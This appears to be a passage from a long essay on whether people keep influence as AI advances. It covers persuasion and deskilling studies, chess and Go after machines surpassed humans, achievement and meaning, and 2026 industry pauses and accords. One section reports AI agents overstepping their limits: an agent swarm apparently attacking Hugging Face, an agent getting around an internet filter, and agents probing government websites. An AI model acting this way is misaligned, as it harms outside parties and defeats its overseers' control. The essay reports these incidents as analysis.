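In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more, and people who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more.

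Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey. Neither the effect of human persuaders nor any effect on donations was detectable by then. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and these effects added up, it would take about seven conversations to produce a lasting shift as large as the initial one. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects do add up. Their participants were also paid to keep talking, whereas a voter at home can end the conversation at any time.

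A side gains influence if it alone has the best AI. If both sides have it, the developers gain influence, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

### Thinking without AI afterwards

People who change their minds too easily in conversation might still recover by thinking the matter over alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how well people work alone just after using AI. In their largest experiment, 667 Americans did three easy fraction problems. About half then did 11 more with GPT-5 available to give the answers, while the others worked unaided. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

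The people who had used AI solved 71% of the final fraction problems, compared with 77% for the others. In a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, the gap was larger, 76% against 89%. AI users in that experiment also skipped more questions, 8% against 1%. In the fraction experiment, the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

Participants who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final fraction problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had similar scores at the start, but people chose how to use the AI, so something else about them might explain the difference.

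The AI users may have done worse because they missed the practice that the people without AI had just had on 11 problems, so the result does not establish that fifteen minutes of AI use harmed anyone's ability to think. Nobody earned more for a right answer, so participants lost no money by giving up. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately, so we don't know whether the gap would disappear by the next day or grow with months of use.

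Fraction problems have right answers, so that experiment is about people's ability to check AI, not about what they want. Reading is closer to political judgement, because a voter who gives up on a difficult text has to rely on someone else's summary.

Working adults often report that AI has expanded what they can do. Choudhuri and Houck (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft. About 37% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach, and developers said they had learned new skills with AI. But people can do something with AI's help without learning to do it themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use come mostly from people who already have the relevant skills and don't show what anyone is learning. Controlled studies measure learning, but mostly among students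 and beginners, and they can't show what happens over years of ordinary use.

### When the standards change too

Someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote still has standards by which it was wrong. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that AI could change those standards as well. The argument has five steps:

1. People notice a loss when things get worse by their own standards.
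2. They learn those standards from their culture, including its stories, its news and the people they talk to.
3. AI increasingly produces cultural works, selects who sees them and replaces people in conversation.
4. AI could therefore change a culture and its standards together, so that the result looks fine to the people it has changed.
5. Complaints, boycotts and elections would then be poor safeguards, because nobody would feel that anything was missing.

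Unlike people who can't find work, people who lose their own judgement may not notice. Sahoo offers no data, but the Claude users who kept praising the conversations that had misled them are a small example.

The argument also exposes a gap in the definition of situational disempowerment, which measures how far people depart from values they already have. A child who gets her first opinions about forests from an AI has no earlier values to depart from, so she could act on those opinions all her life without counting as disempowered.

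Sahoo is right that contentment alone can't show that a culture is healthy, but it can't show that anything is wrong either. By the nineteenth century, many Europeans condemned the slave trade by standards that most of their ancestors had lacked, and few people today would call that change a loss. We need some other reason to think that a new set of standards is worse.

Step 4 is also less likely if some people keep the old standards. By the 1970s, few Māori children in New Zealand were growing up speaking Māori. Starting in 1982, elders and parents who could still see what was disappearing opened preschools that taught in Māori. A change that reached every community and generation at once would leave fewer such people. Old books and repeated surveys would still show that opinions had changed, but not whether the change was for the better.

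Because people may not notice the loss afterwards, Sahoo wants safeguards beforehand. Governments would track how much of their culture people still make, select and discuss with one another. Citizens' assemblies with binding powers would set rules for new kinds of cultural AI before companies released them. Acting early follows from the argument, but it also favours the present generation's standards. For example, an assembly in the 1790s might well have restricted novels, which critics at the time warned were corrupting young women.

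### What makes an influence illegitimate

Nobody chooses their first values. Parents pass on a religion, schools teach a national history, and newspapers influence what people get angry about. Nobody would ever have had a judgement of their own if it had to be free of outside influence.

The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how she came to have it. Roughly, it is her own if she would not have resisted the process that produced it had she paid attention to that process, and if the process did not impair her ability to reflect. A woman who loves chess because her father taught her will probably not mind being reminded of that, but a man will probably mind discovering that his AI praised a political party because the party had paid for it.

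Christman's condition about reflection partly answers Sahoo's worry, because someone's approval doesn't count if the influence has made them worse at questioning it. But the condition is hard to apply, because somebody would have to decide what unimpaired reflection looks like, and that judgement also comes from a culture.

Deference can be legitimate. Sharma and colleagues compare AI with doctors, who control access to medicines and shape what patients believe about their own health. This gives doctors considerable power over patients' judgement, so the profession trains them to act in patients' interests and respect their choices. Patients can also ask for a second opinion. An AI adviser whose developer earns money from advertisers has no duty to do the same for its users unless the law or a contract creates one.

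Another difference is how many people one source reaches. Suppose 10,000 teachers each push their pupils' political views in a random direction, typically by 10 points. These pushes mostly cancel out, so the average across all pupils moves by about 0.1 points. An AI that pushes everybody 2 points in the same direction moves the average twenty times as far, although each push is much smaller.

Human teachers have some biases in common, and national curricula and state broadcasters have long pushed opinion across whole countries in one direction. That is why democracies argue about who controls them. There is the same reason to argue about who controls an AI that hundreds of millions of people consult, and what it tells them is harder to scrutinise because the conversations are private.

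### Whether AI can improve people's judgement

AI could also free people from opinions they hold for bad reasons. In a 2024 experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had believers in conspiracy theories explain their reasons to GPT-4, which answered them point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Few people would object to this process if they saw how it worked. But Costello and other colleagues have since found that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on the AI's instructions.

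The other studies also give some reason for optimism. Accurate advice improved people's answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which practising maths with GPT-4 hurt high-school students' later unaided work, but a version designed as a tutor did less harm. An AI could likewise ask a voter what she values before telling her anything about a bill, then show her where her opinion conflicts with those values. Few people have a friend with the patience and knowledge to do this.

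Whether companies will offer such an AI depends partly on what their training rewards. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from up to 32 did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Training on such scores may therefore not worsen the problem, but it won't solve it. Training directly on users' ratings looks riskier, because users rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others.

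Competing advisers would help even if none were neutral. In the town voting on its forest, suppose every voter heard from AI advisers on both sides, and each side won over one in ten of its opponents. Support for building would rise only from 45% to 46%, and the plan would fail, as it would have without AI. This works only if the two sides are about equally persuasive and developers let their models argue for either side.

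## Work that is valued because a person does it

People might want a person to do certain work even if AI could do it better. Such work is more likely to remain human work permanently than work that is merely difficult for AI, but the people who do it would not necessarily have any influence.

### Two senses of a meaningful contribution

A contribution can be meaningful because it changes an outcome or because it is worth making regardless of its effect, and either reason can apply without the other.

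In 2000, Theresa LePore, who ran elections in Palm Beach County, Florida, listed the presidential candidates across two facing pages so that the print could be larger for older voters. Political scientists later estimated that the confusing layout had led more than 2,000 Democratic voters to choose Pat Buchanan by mistake. George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Few people have influenced an election as much as LePore did, even though designing a ballot is work that hardly anyone would do for its own sake.

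A singer in a choir of eighty could stay at home without the audience hearing a difference, but singing may be one of the best things in her life.

One can tell the two senses apart by asking whether a person would still want to do something if the result would be the same without her. The singer would still want to sing. A doctor who only wants patients to recover should be glad to hand the work over to a machine that cures more of them. Many doctors also want to be the one who helps, and they may not know how much that matters to them until a machine can do the work instead.

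### Preferring a person and requiring one

The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. One of his three answers is comparative advantage. The other two depend on people caring about how a task is done as well as its outcome.

Susskind says "preference limits" arise when customers would rather have a person do the work. Their reasons may be aesthetic, as when visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a man painted it. They may enjoy human achievement, so a race between robots would draw less interest than one between the best human sprinters. Or they may want empathy. Machines can already recognise many emotions, but a dying patient may want someone who also feels emotion, and Susskind sees no progress towards machines that can.

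He warns that professionals often overestimate how much their clients value empathy. Accountants used to offer a personal touch, but many taxpayers only wanted a correct tax return and switched to software.

Moral limits arise when people believe that a person *ought* to do a task, as many do about firing a weapon or sentencing a criminal. Some think only a rational being can exercise moral judgement, and others think only a person can be held to account. A third reason is solidarity, because a defendant and a human judge share the capacity to reason, and the judge uses that capacity to decide the case.

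Susskind doubts that all these limits will last. Few people would insist on a human no matter how much worse the human performed. Suppose a patient would accept up to one extra missed cancer in a hundred to have a human doctor. If the doctor misses five in a hundred, the patient will choose the doctor over an AI that misses four and a half, but not over an AI that misses only one. Tastes could also change, and people might come to admire music because a machine made it.

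Moral limits on the use of AI are equally fragile if they depend partly on results. Someone who wants human judges because they can explain their decisions should switch to AI judges once AI explains its decisions better. Improvements in AI don't undercut a belief that is entirely independent of results, but Susskind expects people to find even such a belief harder to hold as the results improve.

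### Which of this work carries influence

Workers have some leverage when customers insist on a person, because their employers can't replace them with machines. A strike by hospice nurses would hurt patients who wanted human company. A strike by footballers would disappoint many fans, but it wouldn't stop power stations or laboratories. A chess champion has even less leverage, since a different champion would change almost nothing outside chess. Artists are a partial exception because a novel can change what its readers want from their government, though AI-written novels would compete for the same readers.

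A judge is in a different position, because her verdict may decide whether a man spends ten years in prison. How much influence she keeps depends on why people want a human judge. If the defendant only wants to see a human face, she could read out a verdict that AI had written. If people want the defendant to be judged by another person, she would have to be able to reach a different verdict from the AI's and have it stand.

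If work is reserved for people on moral grounds, because it calls for human judgement or solidarity, those people must be able to influence the outcome. A preference for human company doesn't require this. Accountability protects human influence less well, because a government could hold an official responsible for every decision she signs even if she had no time to read them. She would then be blamed for mistakes she could not have prevented.

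The same reasoning applies to legislators. If voters believe that only people may decide how to weigh a child's wait for surgery against a pensioner's, they have a reason to insist that legislators make that decision themselves. Legislators could then keep a good deal of influence, as long as voters still believed this and could enforce that demand.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess tournaments, sponsors and audiences survived after machines became the best players, though Kasparov wondered whether they would when he lost to Deep Blue. In December 2022 the website Chess.com announced that it had 100 million members. That figure counts accounts, not regular players. Many people took up the game during lockdowns or after watching a television drama about a chess prodigy, and they plainly weren't put off by engines that could beat everyone.

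Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, seemed harder for machines to master than chess. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one.

South Koreans kept playing Go. About 9.2 million people there could play in 2015 and 8.83 million in 2023, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Ten Years After the AlphaGo Shock* (2026). People seldom forget the rules, though, so the number would have held up even if many had stopped playing. Professional Go also continues. Kim Ji-seok, who has won more than 1,000 professional games, told the newspaper that fans want to watch two people do their best more than they want the right answer. Lee, now a professor, has become more relaxed. Yeon's *"I Lost My Job to AI Too, No Need to Panic"*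 (2026) takes its title from him.

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top Go player, beat the AI program KataGo 2–1 in a match that rich Korean fans organised. In *go lives*, a Go teacher explains to Lantz that Shin had a two-stone head start worth about 18 points, so nobody concluded that people had caught up with AI. The sponsors still hope to hold a match every year.

Top Go players have kept their audience but lost much of their influence over how others play. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, recounts that in 1996 the great player Go Seigen called one move in a popular opening poor, and professionals soon stopped playing it. A Dong-A Ilbo reporter found that computer hardware had replaced the shelves of famous players' games at Korea's national Go association. A coach of the Korean national team mostly studies games between AI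 programs. Professionals used to study in groups, but these faded as players turned to AI, according to Segye Ilbo's *Professionals' Study Groups Wither*.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used an AI program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After 2016–17, players made better moves and more often tried moves that nobody had played before. Memorising AI moves can't be the only explanation, but the study doesn't establish exactly how AI led to the improvement.

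It is less clear that people became lastingly more original. Hong Soon-man, a professor at Yonsei University, devised an index of new moves that rose from just over 0.3 in 2015 to nearly 0.6 after AlphaGo. It fell from about 2019, when professionals began training with KataGo. Beheim compared the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600 and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption, though this doesn't rule out more novelty later in the game. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) points out that AI can't be solely responsible for the declining variety of openings, because that variety peaked in the early 1980s.

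Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how complex games are by estimating how much the fate of each group of stones depends on the others. Professionals now play more complex positions than they used to. The rise began after 2008, when Go programs were improving but still lost to professionals, and peaked in 2016–2019. Players still make errors at a higher rate as fights accumulate, so they have learned to enter complex positions without fully mastering them.

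In a survey of chess experts reported in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had made players' styles more alike, and all thought that surprise still matters when people play each other.

### What games cannot show

Chess and Go survived partly because their organisers can ban computer help during a tournament, and every player accepts the same rule. A drug company that banned AI from its laboratories would have to compete with companies that used it, and its customers would want the drug that worked best, whoever discovered it.

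Players also know clearly whether they have won a game. Cerioli and colleagues note that decisions outside games involve missing information and noisy results. As with research taste, people may therefore keep an advantage over AI for longer in politics than in Go, but they may also learn less from AI in politics.

A law binds people who never agreed to it, so citizens have a reason to care who makes it, even if they have no interest in watching human legislators at work. A chess player's mistake only loses her a game, so the popularity of chess is no evidence of how strongly citizens would insist on human legislators.

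Games also don't show that a preference for human work could create many jobs. Millions of spectators can watch the same two players, so a popular game needs few professionals. Care could employ far more people if patients still wanted a human, because each hospice nurse can look after only a small number of patients.

### The achievement gap

Lee's retirement is also the opening example in an argument by the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm. They worry that automation will leave an "achievement gap", in which valuable things happen at work but no worker can claim them as an achievement. In their account, four things determine how great an achievement is:

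- The value of what the person produces.
- Her causal contribution, which has to be significant and not just lucky. Buying a winning lottery ticket is not an achievement.
- What she commits to it, such as effort, time or years of training.
- How voluntarily she does it.

These are matters of degree, and one has to weigh them together. A marathon may be easier for a professional than for a beginner, but the professional's years of training count as commitment.

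Danaher and Nyholm think automation threatens the first three. A worker who maintains a machine or follows its instructions usually contributes less of value than she did before, and needs less skill. Even AlphaGo's programmers can't take credit for its best moves, because they didn't find them. People could look for achievement in teams or outside work, though AI might do the valuable part there too.

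*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, accepts that automation threatens achievement but argues that the idea of an achievement gap rests on conceptual ambiguities. Danaher and Nyholm present the gap as the reverse of a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and nobody deserves the blame. The comparison seems strained to me in only one respect. Victims of a harm may be owed an answer from somebody, while patients who receive a cure lose nothing if nobody deserves the praise.

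The account gives different results for two scientists who work with AI. The first is a biologist who suspects that a common gut bacterium causes a rare disease. She asks an AI, which designs and runs the experiments and confirms the link within a week. The result is valuable, and if nobody else would have asked for years, she has had influence. If her suspicion came from two decades of studying the disease, her contribution wasn't luck, and those decades count as commitment. She can claim the question as an achievement, but not the experiments. If she had instead sent the AI a thousand guesses and one had turned out right, she would be closer to the lottery winner.

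Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks scientists still have a role in finding which problem to solve. At an event in Seoul, covered in Asia Today's *Ten Years of AlphaGo*, he said this takes human intuition and creativity. Suppose a biologist thought of a question that AI would have asked a day later. She could be just as proud of having thought of it, but her only influence would be that it was asked a day sooner.

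The second scientist is a mathematician who spends two years working through a proof that an AI has found. She contributed nothing to the proof, and the theorem would be just as well established without her. But she produced her own understanding of it, which no machine could do for her, and she did so by choice and with great effort. Her understanding is therefore an achievement by Danaher and Nyholm's conditions, even if it changes nothing outside her own head. She gains influence only if she uses what she has learned, such as by explaining the proof to people who then use it differently.

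Ryu Dong-wan, who trains young Go players, says in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *Ryu Dong-wan on the Future of Korean Go in the Age of AI* that pupils should understand why an AI chooses a move instead of memorising it. But memorising can help. Shin Jinseo got through a complicated corner fight in his second game against KataGo because he had learned the answers from KataGo beforehand. His win still seems to be his own achievement, because he had studied for years and had to judge the rest of the board himself.

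People may feel a loss of achievement even when they do well. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* describes a caption-writing contest in which teams of people and AI took the top places, but the people on those teams felt less ownership of their captions.

### Purpose and authorship

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which technology can achieve practically anything without human effort. People would lose their jobs and many of their reasons for doing things in their free time. For example, exercising for your health would have little point if a pill worked better.

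Bostrom thinks people could still have purposes after advanced AI. Some would be artificial, meaning that a person adopts a goal to have something to strive for. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a machine that drops it in for her is no help. Other purposes can come from people's ties to one another. If a man's grandmother wants him to sing at her birthday, a robot with a better voice can't take his place. Bostrom also thinks that pleasure, rich experience and absorbing activities could make a life good even if it had less purpose than lives do now.

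In *Does meaning require authorship?*, Gervet takes the opposing view that many people find meaning in "being a cause" and would not be satisfied with good results they had no part in. Scientists hope to discover something themselves, and founders hope to create something useful. He fears that people would have plenty to do but that the future would no longer depend on them, and asks whether they could be content to watch history without shaping it.

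The view is awkward for anyone who wants to help others. A doctor who needs to be the one who saves lives has a reason to regret a cure that helps her patients but makes her unnecessary. If she cares more about them than about her own role, she should accept losing it.

Whether people could still live meaningful lives also depends on how large an effect a meaningful life requires. If it required changing the course of history, most people who have ever lived would have failed, including most voters today. Parents, friends and teachers find meaning in changing a few lives, and they could still do so in Bostrom's world, although AI might compete with them for a child's attention.

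Ordinary people could lose their share in collective self-government. A nurse who never changed a law may still value living in a country whose citizens can change its laws, or belonging to a species that decides its own future. Golf and birthday songs can't replace that, because they don't determine how everyone lives. Bostrom's account gives good reason to think that people without influence could have lives worth living, but someone who values self-government for its own sake would still have lost something.

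## Which human contributions count during the transition

People who value self-government still have time to work on keeping it. The transition runs from when AI does a large share of intellectual work to when it does nearly all of it. During it, people can still discover and settle things that AI hasn't, but AI will soon be able to repeat much of what they do. The value of a contribution therefore depends on what would have happened a few years later without it.

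### Sooner or different

Suppose a team of doctors finds a treatment in 2027 that AI would have found in 2029. If the treatment does 10 units of good a year, the team has added 20 units. From 2029 on, treatment is no better than it would have been without them.

Now suppose a campaigner gets a safety rule passed that does only 1 unit of good a year, and nobody else would have managed it. Over 50 years the rule adds 50 units. But if there is a 10% chance each year that somebody repeals it, the expected total is

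1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 10,

or half of what the doctors achieved. The rule does more good than the treatment only if the yearly chance of repeal is below about 4.5%.

The doctors made a result happen sooner, while the campaigner changed which result happened, which is called steering. Steering can be worth far more if the change lasts. But if another campaigner would have got the same rule passed five years later, the first only made it happen sooner and added at most 5 units.

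In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord thinks many apparently permanent improvements would have happened eventually without the people who made them. Agriculture began independently in at least five parts of the world, so humanity would probably have taken it up even if one group of early farmers hadn't. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so its inventors may have made a more lasting difference.

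Getting a result sooner can still matter a great deal. If the disease kills 10,000 people a year, the doctors save 20,000 people who would have died before AI produced the same result. Timing can also change what happens next. A software patch that arrives the day before an attack may prevent it, even if AI would have written the same patch a week later.

### The area under the curve

Ord compares the two kinds of contribution with a graph of how well humanity is doing at each moment until it comes to an end. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. Bringing all progress forward shifts the curve to the left, and if the end date stays the same, this adds roughly

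(final level − present level) × time gained.

Humanity skips a short period at today's level and gains an equally long one at the final level. But if progress also brings the end forward, for instance because a dangerous technology arrives sooner, humanity loses the first period without gaining the second.

Suppose humanity lasts another 1,000 years, and the value produced each year starts at 1 unit, ends at 5 and averages 4. Bringing everything forward by a year adds 4 units if the end date stays fixed, but subtracts 1 unit if the end also comes a year earlier. Making every year 1% better adds 40 units. If humanity lasts 100,000 years with the same levels, the 1% improvement adds 4,000 units, while bringing everything forward by a year still adds at most 4.

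This comparison favours steering, but it assumes that an improvement can last for the whole future. Ord accepts that few improvements last that long. He thinks the best candidates are changes to values shortly before those values become locked in, and actions that prevent an irreversible loss such as extinction. His graph also leaves out any part of morality that isn't about the amount of value, such as personal freedom.

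We don't know whether faster progress would also bring humanity's end forward. In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) suggests that people could respond by advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. For example, a biologist might work on detecting new viruses before tools for designing them become common. Her work would bring a result forward, but it could also steer the course of progress by changing the order in which the two technologies arrive.

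### When to do the work

Even useful work can be done too early. In the 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord compares planning for distant dangers to being nearsighted. A researcher who spends a decade on one danger may learn that another was more serious, or that others would have done her work anyway. If she waits, she can see the problem more clearly.

Other work is better done early. A group heading in the wrong direction wastes less if it changes course soon. A person who learns a useful skill at 25 has longer to use it than one who learns it at 50. Ord thinks an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred later hours of work. Some research has to go through a long series of steps, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

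Ord guessed that doing specific research immediately might have less than a tenth of the value of doing the same research later. At the time, the median expert expected roughly human-level AI around 2040. There is now less time to wait, but AI may soon do the research cheaply, which is a new reason to wait. AI also makes some recruiting less valuable. A hundred hours of programming may be worth very little in 2035, but a hundred people who understand AI and hold public office could still be worth a great deal.

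### What can wait for better AI

If AI will soon be much better at solving problems, perhaps people should leave most of them to it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) agree that this makes sense for some work, such as searching by hand for new drugs. Once AI can search far faster, earlier human efforts will hardly matter, except to patients who benefit in the meantime.

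They argue that other problems can't wait, some because they will arrive before AI can solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and nobody could then use a more capable AI to restore democracy, because the group would control that AI too.

Work on other problems has to start early. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives often stay in their jobs for years, so the people in charge at a crucial moment may already be in place. Early rules can also become precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged.

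An agreement to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to build superintelligence. A country with a 20% chance of winning all the resulting power would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of it, because the first fifth is worth more to it than any later fifth. Once it has won, it no longer has this reason to share. The deal would therefore have to be binding, but it is unclear who could hold the winner to it, just as it was unclear who could hold nineteenth-century elites to their promises of money to the poor.

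MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but human thought and official procedures wouldn't speed up to match. They compare this to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

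AI advisers could help with this, but people would have to be ready to use them. A government that needs two years to approve new software might not get its adviser until after the crisis. Simplifying the approval process now could help more than trying to work out the advice in advance.

### The argument from early choices

These examples support a broader argument that people now have unusual influence:

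1. During the transition, people will settle which values developers train into AI, who controls it, what rights AI systems have and which institutions oversee them.
2. Some of these choices could last much longer than political choices have in the past.
3. People still have votes, jobs and skills that give them influence, and later generations may have less.
4. The same effort can therefore change more now than it could before or after.

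AI could preserve a government's aims, just as it could preserve a dead founder's. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a regime that keeps a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and replaces its staff with new copies indefinitely.

Some rules would also make themselves hard to reverse. If a country gave every copy of an AI system a vote, people who regretted this would have to outvote the copies to repeal it.

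The first objection is that people may not know which changes would improve the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that in 1925 even a careful forecaster would have missed many of the challenges of the next century. Suppose the campaigner's rule has a 60% chance of adding 50 units of value and a 40% chance of subtracting 50. Its expected value is only 10 units. Making a rule permanent does little good if the people who choose it are barely better than chance at telling good rules from bad ones.

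Wiser people, or AI, might later correct early mistakes. If they repeal a bad rule after five years but keep a good one, the expected value rises to 28 units, because the mistake loses only 5 units. But if they would also have introduced the good rule after five years, the expected value falls to 1 unit. We therefore have less reason to settle questions for later decision-makers if we expect them to be better at deciding.

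This is a strong objection to fixing particular values now, but a much weaker one to work that affects whether later decision-makers will be wise or able to change anything. Preventing a coup or keeping a constitution open to amendment means stopping those who would take away the ability of people in 2060 to choose, but it doesn't require knowing what those people ought to want.

Later dangers can also undo early success. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. In a simple version of his model, humanity has a 20% chance of being destroyed each century and so survives another four centuries on average. Making this century perfectly safe raises the average to five. If the risk is 10%, it raises the average from nine centuries to ten, which is also a gain of one century. Early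 choices can add much more only if they also reduce later risks, or if those risks are going to fall anyway.

Finally, one person usually has a tiny share in a choice that affects everyone. That share can still be valuable when a lot depends on the result, as with voting, but shares are far from equal. Someone who drafts the principles a company uses to train its AI may affect millions of conversations, while most people in those conversations have no say in the principles. The argument therefore shows at most that some people have unusual influence now. Others might gain it by joining a group or changing jobs.

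### Deciding what to build

The largest early choice is whether to build labour-replacing AI at all. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that people can still decline. Aguirre would legally limit the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, and make them strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. He thinks governments could enforce the limits through the few companies that make the specialised chips. AI tools that lack this combination of abilities could still help with medicine and science.

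Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that one company stopping alone would mainly change which company was ahead. For a joint pause, companies in several countries would need to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, it would be hard for them to check on one another, as they would also have to do.

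Aguirre is right that nothing about chips or software forces people to build such a system. But a decision that many rivals have to make together is harder than one a company can make alone, and in 2026 individual companies made several decisions on their own.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

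A second pause followed that month. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributes it to an agent that got around a filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot, but the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that the company also dropped its plan to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, because it didn't reliably stay within limits people had set.

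In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

In all these cases, the company's own leaders decided to stop training or testing, and it stopped. That is good evidence that they have effective influence over their own systems, but much weaker evidence of steering. A two-week pause only delays the next model by about two weeks unless the company uses the time to build it differently. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards, and if those last, they may matter more than the delay.

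The pauses did little to slow the rest of the industry. Google announced its new Gemini model on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause. OpenAI itself moved most of the computing power it took from Astra-class models in August to other models. The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the most likely to have changed what the public gets, but if OpenAI released a safer version a few months later, the decision would mostly have delayed the release.

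### Amodei's appeal

Other decisions in 2026 were meant to bind more than one company. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the binding rules that Anthropic proposed alongside the essay. The rules would require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire a financially independent evaluator.

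In September, Amodei went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the Indian news agency ANI, the essay sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman supported the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

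Within days, Amodei had therefore persuaded a major rival to make a specific promise, but neither company agreed to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The evaluators could still make a later agreement to slow down easier, since companies would need someone to check that their rivals were complying.

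A company can drop such a promise whenever it chooses. In February, Anthropic itself had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Neither the essay nor the 2026 staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" gave outsiders a way to make a company comply.

### The accord and the state laws

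On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The president and the companies' leaders decided what to sign, without a vote in Congress. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*.

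The accord may make outside audits normal, and a future Congress could make them a legal duty. Without such a law, the accord's effect depends on what auditors are allowed to see and whether companies act on the findings. In early October the accord was a week old, so there was hardly any evidence on either point.

State legislators have had more success imposing duties on developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and developers have to register from November. Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither requires companies to get state permission before training or releasing a model.

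Several companies published safety plans before any law required it, so some of what the laws require would have existed anyway. The laws matter more for preventing companies from quietly stopping. In terms of the campaigner's example, they reduce the yearly chance that somebody undoes the practice. Congress could still override them, but only through a public decision by people whom voters can remove. Ordinary citizens also have a clearer part in these laws than in the other 2026 events discussed here, because they elect the legislators and governors.

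So far, people outside AI companies have mostly changed when the companies release models and what they have to disclose. There is much less evidence that outsiders have changed which systems the companies build.

### How long the transition may last

Whether slow institutions can do more depends on how much time they have. Most forecasts estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, not how long the transition will last. A rough estimate of its length is the time from 2026, when AI already writes most of the code at some AI companies, to the forecast dates.

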